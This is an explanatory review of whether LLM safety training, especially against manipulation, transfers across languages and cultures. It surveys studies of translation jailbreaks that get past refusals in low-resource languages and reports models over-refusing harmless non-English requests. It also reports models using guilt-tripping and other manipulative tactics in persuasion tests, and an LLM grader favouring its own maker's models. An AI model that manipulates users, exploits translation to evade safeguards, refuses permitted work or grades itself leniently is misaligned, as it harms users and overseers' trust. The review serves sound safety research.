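# Does language-model training against manipulation carry over to other languages and cultures?

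## What is manipulation by a language model, and how is restraint trained?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for advice about money, health and politics, so a model's wording can change what someone believes or does. Developers therefore train their models to avoid manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. Most of the published data for safety training and testing is in English, but the chatbots answer in dozens of languages, to people with different customs of persuasion. Few researchers have directly measured whether restraint learned in English also holds in Hindi, Swahili or Korean. Much of the evidence comes from studies of related behaviours, chiefly refusing harmful requests and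 flattering users, so it supports only inferences about manipulation.

### Reasons and pressure

Suppose a user writes to the chatbot of a meal-planning app. Her plan costs £12 a month, she has opened the app twice in six months, and she wonders whether to cancel. The chatbot could reply that each use has cost her about £36, that the free version would keep her saved recipes, and that she can subscribe again later at the same price. Or it could say that leaving would be a blow to the small team that has done so much for her, and falsely claim that her price expires at midnight.

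*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two kinds of reply, and Google DeepMind has since built its tests on that distinction. The paper divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and defines persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative, and output of either form is likely to change or strengthen what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision.

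A reply that argued for keeping the plan would also be rational persuasion if its facts were correct and relevant to her choice.

The invented deadline is deception, which El-Sayed and colleagues treat as a kind of manipulation that plants a false belief. The line about the team works through guilt and may contain no falsehood. If the chatbot had threatened to send a debt collector unless she stayed, that would be coercion, which uses open threats rather than the covert tactics of manipulation. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user against the facts or the user's interest, is easy to confuse with all of these. If the user had written that only a quitter would cancel, a sycophantic model would have agreed, and it would have agreed just as readily with the opposite. El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy among the features that build trust and rapport, which a model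 can use for sound argument or for manipulation.

These categories overlap in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body. An appeal to emotion isn't necessarily manipulative, because sound deliberation takes relevant feelings into account. Whether a sentence is manipulative can also depend on the facts, since a warning that the price rises at midnight gives the customer a reason to buy sooner if it is true.

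Philosophers often add that a manipulator must act intentionally and covertly. El-Sayed and colleagues quote an account of that kind but leave both conditions out of their working definition, which concerns only what an output is likely to do. The definition can therefore be applied to software without first deciding whether a model intends anything.

El-Sayed and colleagues do not count sound arguments as rational persuasion if the listener does not speak the language or cannot follow the jargon. They place such arguments closer to disguised manipulation. They also mention that an AI system could exploit a user's weak command of a language. A chatbot might therefore fail a Tamil speaker without trying to make her feel guilty, by arguing in English legal terms. Philosophers also dispute whose norms should decide what counts as undue pressure.

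### Eight cues and two measurements

To measure manipulation, researchers need something a grader can count. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses eight manipulative cues from the earlier paper's longer list. The researchers chose these eight after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, who judged them the most important threats to a person's ability to deliberate. The right-hand column below applies each cue to the meal-planning app.

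| Cue | What it involves | How it might sound to the subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by failing to act | "The team gave up weekends for you, and this is the thanks." |
| Appeal to fear | Stirring up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating dangers or making them up | "People who stop planning meals end up ill and in debt." |
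| Othering and maligning | Setting an in-group against an out-group that takes the blame | "Quitters are the reason loyal customers pay more." |
| Doubt in environment | Undermining confidence in the people and institutions around the user | "Your friends and those review sites are not on your side." |
| Doubt in perception | Unsettling the user's trust in her own memory, abilities or view of events | "You use the app far more than you remember." |
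| False promises | Offering a reward that the speaker cannot secure and that will very probably never come | "Stay, and you will be ten kilos lighter by spring." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to fall in with the norms of a person, a group or society | "Every serious parent keeps the plan." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision with a short time limit or a sense of shortage | "This price disappears at midnight." |

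Propensity is how often a model uses such cues. Akbulut and colleagues measure it as the share of a model's responses that contain at least one cue, and also calculate it for each cue separately. If a chatbot writes 200 replies to people who want to cancel and 18 of them contain a cue, its propensity is 9 per cent. Efficacy is how far the messages change what people believe or do, compared with people who never talked to the model. In Google DeepMind's experiment on people in three countries, higher propensity did not reliably go with higher efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive" efficacy because participants may have changed their beliefs or behaviour for good reasons as well as bad ones. A study that reports only efficacy therefore cannot show that a model manipulated anybody.

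Propensity is also hard to measure. Counting cues by hand across thousands of responses is slow, so Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge's accuracy was 0.948. The team then assembled a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and two lay people labelled each one. Against those labels, accuracy fell to 0.573. Experts who looked at a small sample of the hard cases agreed only weakly with the judge (0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and no better than chance with the lay labellers (−0.046). Informed readers therefore disagree about borderline manipulation even before a change of language makes the task harder.

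### From raw text to a trained preference

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous collection of text, which includes sales patter and propaganda as well as encyclopaedias. After pretraining, the model can produce either reply to the subscriber. In instruction tuning, developers train it on example requests with good answers until it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. They then collect preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which is better. The labels come from people or from another model that follows written rules. Safety training, which teaches the model which responses to avoid, uses both instruction tuning and preference data.

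The subscription case would make a typical pair. The prompt, *x*, is the user's question. The preferred response, *y_w* (w for "winner"), gives the cost per use and mentions the free version. The rejected response, *y_l* (l for "loser"), uses the guilt and the invented deadline.

A developer can use such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The developer fits the scores so that the probability that a labeller prefers *y_w* to *y_l* is σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from the starting model, π_ref.

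Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the best possible model under that penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

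$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of another response to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the labeller's probability and taking the negative logarithm yields the DPO loss, the quantity that training pushes down over a data set *D* of pairs:

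$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the model in training. Before the first update it is identical to π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the subscription pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the honest reply by 10 and lowers that of the manipulative one by 10, with β at 0.1, the bracket equals 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13.

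The formula has no term for guilt, urgency or manipulation. The two replies differ in tone and vocabulary as well as in honesty, and training acts on all of these differences. Only a large and varied set of pairs can make manipulation what the rejected responses have in common. The formula has no term for language either. If every pair in *D* is in English, the loss depends only on the probabilities of English responses, and any effect on the model's answers in Hindi comes through the weights that the two languages share. When a behaviour trained in one language appears in another, researchers call this cross-lingual transfer.

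### The developers' written rules

Some developers publish the conduct they are training for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines root-level rules, which nobody outside the company can override, with defaults that users or the businesses building on its models may override. Most of the root-level rules are prohibitions, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states the aim that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". An older version of the spec also contained the rule "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the commentator thezvi.

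The passage on steering covers how the model itself treats the person it is talking to, while the political rule mainly covers helping someone who wants to manipulate others. The subscriber needs the first kind of protection. The chatbot's operator would like to keep her money, so how well OpenAI's rules protect her depends on which of them an operator can switch off.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, treats non-manipulation as part of honesty. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases.

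OpenAI's passage on steering and its political rule are worded generally, without reference to any language or culture, but a model learns them from specific examples in particular languages.

### How English is the training?

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, searched the abstracts of papers from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 for "safe" or "safety". They labelled nearly 300 papers by hand and discarded 28 per cent as off topic. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others every year, by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Of the English-only papers, 50.6 per cent did not name the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. Yong and colleagues chose these venues because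 they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine-learning conferences, so the imbalance across the whole field may well be larger.

Papers are only a proxy for what companies do. More direct evidence comes from the same study's count of 24 models that ranked high on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and whose developers had published a system report. Twenty supported many languages. Developers reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) for five. Developers may do such training without reporting it, so five is a minimum.

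The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up to work on safety, wrote in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages". Where it does occur, the Forum wrote, it covers a handful of high-resource languages, those with plenty of text to learn from. The Forum's member companies are in a position to know, but the report cites no source for the claim and is about weapons and hacking, not manipulation.

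Public data is also mostly in English. HH-RLHF, a preference data set that Anthropic released in 2022 and that outside researchers have widely used to train models for harmlessness, consists of English conversations. Yong and colleagues also cite a review of publicly available safety tests in which every data set included English and only two were bilingual, in English and Chinese.

Safety training therefore appears to be mostly in English, but we can only infer that the same is true of training against manipulation. Yong and colleagues sorted papers into topics such as jailbreaking, toxicity and privacy, with no category for manipulation. Neither they nor the Forum give a breakdown by language of the examples that teach a model to avoid guilt trips. The English share of those examples could be lower or higher than that of safety data in general.

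### Two English tests

The early tests of manipulation by language models were in English as well. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, borrowed the idea of dark patterns from web design, where the term means features that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote sample prompts by hand, had language models generate more, and ended with 660 prompts in six categories. The categories were brand bias, user retention (feigning friendship to keep someone talking), sycophancy, anthropomorphization (posing as a person), harmful generation, and sneaking (changing the meaning of a text the user asked the model to summarise or rephrase). They tested 14 models on the prompts and had three other models grade the 9,240 responses.

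On average, the graders found a dark pattern in 48 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Their makers have since replaced all three models. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79 per cent, and sycophancy the least common, at 13 per cent.

The 48 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often those models manipulated people. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the patterns, and one of the patterns, harmful generation, need not involve manipulating the user. A model that gives advice on committing a crime, for example, has failed to refuse. They also found that one of the three graders, a Gemini model, judged brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two did. The benchmark does not cover what designers call confirmshaming, the tactic closest to the subscription example, in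 which the option to decline is worded to make the customer feel bad about choosing it. Kran and colleagues suggest that it may be prevalent in models built to push subscriptions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, tested whole conversations. Their framework, PersuSafety, contains 472 persuasion tasks with a harmful goal, such as a financial scam, and 100 with an ethically neutral one. One language model plays the persuader and another, by default GPT-4o, plays the target, for up to 15 turns. Human annotators checked whether the persuader refused the harmful tasks. When it did not refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversation for 15 unethical tactics, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Human checkers put the accuracy of those scores at 92.6 per cent.

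Most of the eight models failed to refuse harmful tasks consistently. Liu and colleagues also found that refusing often did not mean a model behaved well on the tasks it accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more harmful tasks than any other model, but it used manipulative tactics heavily when it went ahead. On the neutral tasks, its guilt-tripping score rose from 0.70 to 1.28 when the researchers told it about the target's emotional weak points.

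The comparison between models needs some caution, because Liu and colleagues scored tactics only on the tasks that a model had accepted. The model that refused most was therefore scored on a smaller and different set of conversations, and it was also the judge. The first problem does not affect the rise in guilt-tripping, which compares one model with itself. That rise is good evidence that training a model to refuse bad requests does not by itself train it to persuade fairly.

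Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that "all of our simulations are conducted in English". They say that persuasive strategies and ethical norms can vary considerably between languages and cultures, and they call for tests in more of them. Of the two behaviours they measured, only refusal has since been widely studied outside English.

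## Does training to refuse harmful requests carry over to other languages?

Training to refuse harmful requests partly carries over to other languages, and how much depends on both the model and the language. Researchers have measured this transfer more thoroughly than that of any other trained behaviour, partly because refusal is easy to test. They translate a list of harmful English requests, give a model both versions and compare the unsafe-response rates, meaning the share of requests the model answers instead of refusing. Papers often call this share the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate, where a jailbreak is any method of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

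### The early findings and later tests

In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Its safeguards failed on under 1 per cent of the requests in English but 79 per cent in low-resource languages, which have little text in a model's training data, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). In high-resource languages the rate stayed below 15 per cent, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). The 79 per cent includes every request that GPT-4 answered in at least one of several low-resource languages, so the rate for any single language would have been lower.

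*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with 15 harmful prompts in 30 languages. Human evaluators read the answers in machine translation and marked each one safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). According to Lemofouet and colleagues' summary, low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measured separately how often a model's answers were harmful and how often they were relevant. Answers in its ten low-resource languages were more often harmful and more often irrelevant than answers in its nine high-resource ones, so a model can be both less safe and less useful in the same language.

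Later tests still find a gap, though its size varies widely. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave 35 (9.3 per cent) to the 375 translations of those requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. That is far below the earlier 79 per cent, but the model and the way of counting both differ, so the comparison doesn't reliably measure progress. One program translated the requests and another labelled the answers, and according to the paper, errors in either step could account for some of the gap.

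The unsafe-response rate can depend more on the model than on the language of the request. The table gives this rate, in per cent, for three open models in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers translated requests in dozens of languages.

| Language | Qwen-27B | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Arabic | 0.2 | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| Bengali | 0.2 | 14.0 | 25.1 |
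| Amharic | 0.6 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

Qwen hardly ever answered a harmful request in any of the four languages. Olmo answered them about eight times as often in Bengali as in Chinese, but less than a third as often in Amharic as in Bengali. Amharic has far less digital text than Bengali, so scarcity of data alone does not predict these rates.

Transfer can also fail because a model refuses too much in other languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open models in English and 11 other languages. The models had different problems, and averaging their scores would hide both. One refused 94 per cent of a set of harmful requests in English but 74 per cent in Turkish, and its refusal rate dropped significantly in nine of the 11 languages. The other refused harmful requests about as often in every language, but it refused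 6.4 per cent of harmless requests in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 per cent in the other languages.

### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The threat he has in mind is somebody whom a model refuses in English and who tries again in translation. His metric therefore leaves out every request that the model already handled unsafely in English:

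$$\text{bypass rate in language } L = \frac{\text{requests handled safely in English but unsafely in } L}{\text{requests handled safely in English}}$$

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English, handles 80 safely and answers the other 20. When it receives the same requests in a second language, it answers 36, including 16 that it also answered in English and 20 that it had handled safely. The unsafe-response rate in the second language is 36 per cent, but translation did not cause 16 of those failures. The bypass rate covers only the 80 requests the model handled safely in English, so it is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent.

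Migone's mean bypass rates, the average share of requests handled safely in English that led to an unsafe response in translation, ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 per cent. The risk was concentrated in broadly the same language families for every model.

Migone acknowledges that poor translation could explain this ordering of families. Machine translation into some low-resource languages produces degenerate text, and these failures coincide with the families that look riskiest, so the ordering could reflect translation quality rather than the models' safety. But Migone also found that the ordering varied from model to model, even after all his statistical controls. This variation would be hard to explain by bad translation alone, since the models faced the same languages and translation problems.

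Translation failures can distort counts of successful attacks. A harmful request may become harmless in translation. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), a test of five models in the 24 official languages of the European Union, found that this had happened to two of the 19 "harmful" requests that one model accepted in Latvian. A model may also translate a request instead of answering it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compared three automatic scorers on 150 answers to requests in low-resource languages. A scorer that looks for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0 per cent of the answers as successful attacks, a scorer trained for the purpose counted 62.7 per cent, and a third method counted 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

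Poor comprehension can also make a model look safe. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two Llama models and the multilingual model Aya 101 refused many prompts in English but none in Yoruba. Some of their answers did little harm only because the models had not understood the question, which may also be why Olmo's rate was so low in Amharic. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and still had a low unsafe-response rate in all three.

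Machine graders also introduce errors. In a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, several governments' institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that an LLM judge's scores diverged from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese text is plentiful, so having abundant data in a language does not guarantee reliable grading.

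Migone also found that bypass rates do not give a stable ranking of models. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three conditioning schemes (rules for deciding which English results count), though the underlying responses were the same. In a made-up example, a strict model handles 90 of 100 requests safely in English, and a lax model handles 60 of those same 90 safely. In translation, the strict model fails on 27 of its 90 requests (30 per cent) and the lax model on 15 of its 60 (25 per cent), so the lax model ranks higher. If only the 60 requests that both models handled safely in English count, the strict model fails on 12 (20 per cent) and ranks higher. Its failure rate was higher under the first rule because it was also tested on 30 harder requests that the lax model had already failed in English.

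*Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024), which covers 74 languages, similarly limits its harmful questions to those that all four tested models refused in English.

Migone's data appear to come from Welo Data, which sells multilingual data for training AI and so has a commercial interest in the result. The company announced a study of ten models in 79 languages, with 210,000 model-prompt pairs, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*. Welo Data (2026) claimed in a release that prompting in low-resource languages can make a harmful response four to five times as likely. Migone is more careful in his paper, where he concedes both the translation problem and the unstable ranking. His estimates still need replication by someone without a commercial interest in the result.

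### Separating the model from the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, approached the problem with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. A raw exam mark mixes up the candidate's ability and the difficulty of the paper, and item response theory estimates the two separately from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the candidates are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response counts as a right answer. The probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

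$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(R_{jL} - D_{iL})\big), \qquad R_{jL} = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad D_{iL} = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$$

where σ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss, *R* is the model's robustness in that language and *D* is the difficulty of the request there. Four of the parameters carry most of the argument.

| Parameter | What it measures | Invented value |
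|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness, meaning how reliably it responds safely | 2 |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely, estimated from English | 0 |
| γ | Extra difficulty that a language adds to every request | 0.5 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language, beyond everything above | 0 or 2 |

Zhang and colleagues call τ the cross-lingual safety gap. δ is a particular model's advantage or deficit in a language, and α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. γ, τ and δ are all zero in English, which is the baseline.

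With α at 1, the invented model has a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, of responding safely in English. In a language with γ at 0.5, the probability falls to 0.82. If the request also has a τ of 2, perhaps because its topic was rare in the model's training data for that language, the probability falls to 0.38. But if τ is zero and this model happens to have a δ of 1 in that language, the probability is 0.92, which is higher than in English.

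Raising γ for a language has the same effect as raising τ for every request in that language, so the data alone cannot always distinguish the two. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most of the other τ values towards zero. They acknowledge that they chose the 40 using a custom heuristic.

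Their main test set was MultiJail, by Deng and colleagues, which has 315 prompts in each of ten languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at several settings for the randomness of the output, for 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded them. Two of the paper's authors checked 300 responses, and their verdicts of safe or unsafe matched GPT-5.2's 93.2 and 96.6 per cent of the time.

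Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The difference was largest for Grok, whose models gave unsafe responses to 22.0 per cent of prompts in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The count of 22 configurations that did worst in English is less impressive than it looks, because many are the same model at different settings. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. When the statistical model was refitted with one configuration for each of the 16 language models, six did worst in English. DeepSeek's reversal also concerns few responses, because only about 3 per cent of its responses overall were unsafe.

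Poor comprehension does not appear to explain why Grok seemed safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues had another model check Grok's responses for signs that it had not understood the question, and found them in 2.2 per cent of cases. Removing those responses changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 prompt-response pairs from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed compliance in English but short refusals in the low-resource languages.

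On a second test set, XSafety, 22 of the 53 configurations tested did worst in English, the same number as on MultiJail. Eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones showed this reversal. It is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

The study also offers some evidence that refusal does transfer. Zhang and colleagues hid all the results for one language and used a statistical model to predict them. It scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while methods that relied on each language's average did no better than chance. A language model's general robustness and a request's general difficulty therefore predict much of what happens in a language that the statistical model has not seen.

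Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, although six of the 50 largest gaps came from severe mistranslations. The largest gaps clustered in requests about physical crimes such as theft. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated requests with some of the largest τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, often because the request referred to something specific to another country. Because there were so few cases, Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch only as a plausible contributing factor.

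### How both results can hold

Migone's figures suggest that translation often defeats refusal, while Zhang and colleagues found models that refuse more reliably outside English. Both can be right, because a bypass rate counts only the requests that a model refuses in English but answers in translation. The comparison below uses the earlier invented model as Model A and adds a Model B that refuses less reliably in English.

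| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Handled safely in English, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, unsafe in the other language | 20 | 15 |
| Bypass rate | 25% | 25% |
| Unsafe in English, out of 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, still unsafe in the other language | 16 | 12 |
| Total unsafe in the other language, out of 100 | 36 | 27 |

The two models have equal bypass rates, but translation makes Model A less safe overall and Model B safer. The bypass rate leaves out 28 requests that Model B answered in English but refused in the second language. It is useful for judging whether translation can get around a refusal, but the overall refusal rate matters more for someone who writes only in Bengali.

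Chance widens the difference between English and other languages because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Zhang and colleagues found more of these borderline cases in low-resource languages. Some requests that a model refused in English would also get an unsafe answer on a second attempt in English, so researchers need to repeat the English test as a baseline to estimate how much of the bypass rate comes from translation.

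The two studies also sampled different mixes of languages. Migone's 78 were all low-resource, while only three of the ten in the item-response study (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) clearly are. The reversal is concentrated in a few model families, and the ten models that Migone tested may not behave like them. The evidence so far does not support a general rule that chatbots refuse less in languages with less data. Finding out whether a particular model does so in a particular language requires testing it there several times and checking that the translations make sense.

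### Refusal and manipulation

Refusal rates are directly relevant to manipulation that a user requests. MultiJail has a category for fraud and deception. A model that answers such requests in Swahili but not in English can help a swindler manipulate people in Swahili.

These tests provide much less evidence about how a model treats its own user, because manipulation can arise in a conversation where the user asks for nothing harmful. The chatbot should answer the woman who asks whether to cancel her meal-planning subscription, and whether it manipulates her depends on how it answers. Lists of harmful requests don't test this. A model could refuse every harmful request in all 79 languages and still use guilt in Hindi to keep her paying.

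The two kinds of restraint do not always occur together, even in English, as the experiments by Liu and colleagues showed. Zhang and colleagues found that refusal is mostly a single trait, since models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others, but all 18 of their categories were kinds of request. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, made a broader comparison of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that refusal strictness and truthfulness were separate factors. Truthfulness is closer to the subscriber's problem, though a truthful model could still use the guilt trip.

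Harm from ordinary answers does occur outside English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. This was false advice, and nothing suggests that the model was pressing anyone to buy. But a test that counts refusals of translated English requests would have missed these answers, and such tests are common. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers on multilingual safety and found that many relied solely on machine translation of existing tests. Toxicity was the most frequent topic, and other common topics were crime, discrimination and mental health.

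We can infer from refusal only that a behaviour trained mainly in English can appear in other languages, and that it is often weaker there but stronger for some models. We can't infer from this whether the effect of training against manipulation would be weaker or stronger in other languages.

Measuring manipulation across languages will also be harder than measuring refusal. A model that barely understands Yoruba could score as free of manipulation because its garbled answers contain no manipulative tactics such as guilt trips. GPT-5.2 agreed with human readers on more than nine in ten verdicts about refusal across ten languages, but Google DeepMind's judge for detecting manipulative cues was far less reliable on hard cases, even in English.

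## Why do some trained behaviours cross languages and others not?

A behaviour that a model learned from English examples will appear in Hindi if three conditions hold. The model must recognise, in Hindi, the kind of situation the training was about. The training must have changed a part of the model that English and Hindi share. That part must also control what the model writes in Hindi. Researchers have looked for these conditions in two trained behaviours. Training to avoid toxic language (insults, threats and obscenity) carried over from English to many languages, while training to refuse harmful requests carried over to some and largely failed in others.

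### Three links inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to assign a probability to every possible next token. A representation is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a feature of the text, such as a threat or a mention of money. Two languages share a representation if a sentence and its translation produce much the same pattern. The table applies the three links to the meal-planning subscriber, supposing she now writes in Hindi.

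| Link | What must happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The model registers that a reply would put unfair pressure on her | It does not register that a Hindi sentence about the heartbroken team is a guilt trip |
| Sharing | Training acted on a representation that English and Hindi have in common | It taught the model to avoid English phrases such as "last chance", and not false urgency as such |
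| Output | The shared representation controls the Hindi text | The model favours the fair reply internally but writes the sales patter it met in Hindi advertising |

There is good evidence that language models share representations of ordinary concepts across languages. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These triggered a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. This sharing increased with model size. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared representations even in models trained without English or any other dominant language, so they are not merely a by-product of English-heavy training data. The paper also reports that altering a few features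 in the final layers could switch the output language. This suggests that a model works out much of what to say before it settles on a language.

However, the switch into the output language can go wrong. In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), a model was asked a question in Chinese whose answer was Ottawa. Its middle layers had the right city, in English, but it wrote the Chinese word for Toronto. In *PolyFact* (2026), a model retrieved "London" but failed to produce the Spanish "Londres", and extra training that rewarded consistent answers across languages reduced such errors. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) separates these cases from those in which the model never forms the right answer. All three papers are about facts, so they apply to restraint only by analogy, but they show that a model can hold the right content in a shared form and still fail to express it in the output language.

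### Toxic language: English training worked in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on English data alone. For each of 24,576 prompts, the training favoured a non-toxic continuation over a toxic one. They then tested the models in 17 languages with about 1,000 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, some professionally translated and others written for a particular culture. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens, and an automatic scorer rated them for toxicity. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

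| Model | Before English training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

These percentages give the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so the share of continuations that are toxic would be much lower. If every mGPT continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, the 46.8 per cent before training would mean that about 2.5 per cent of continuations were toxic, and the 3.9 per cent afterwards would mean about 0.16 per cent.

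The larger models improved less, probably because of how Li and colleagues trained them. They adjusted all the trainable parameters in the two smallest models but, to save computing power, less than 2 per cent in the four largest. When they also trained the smaller BLOOM model by this partial method, it stayed more toxic than the version with all its parameters adjusted.

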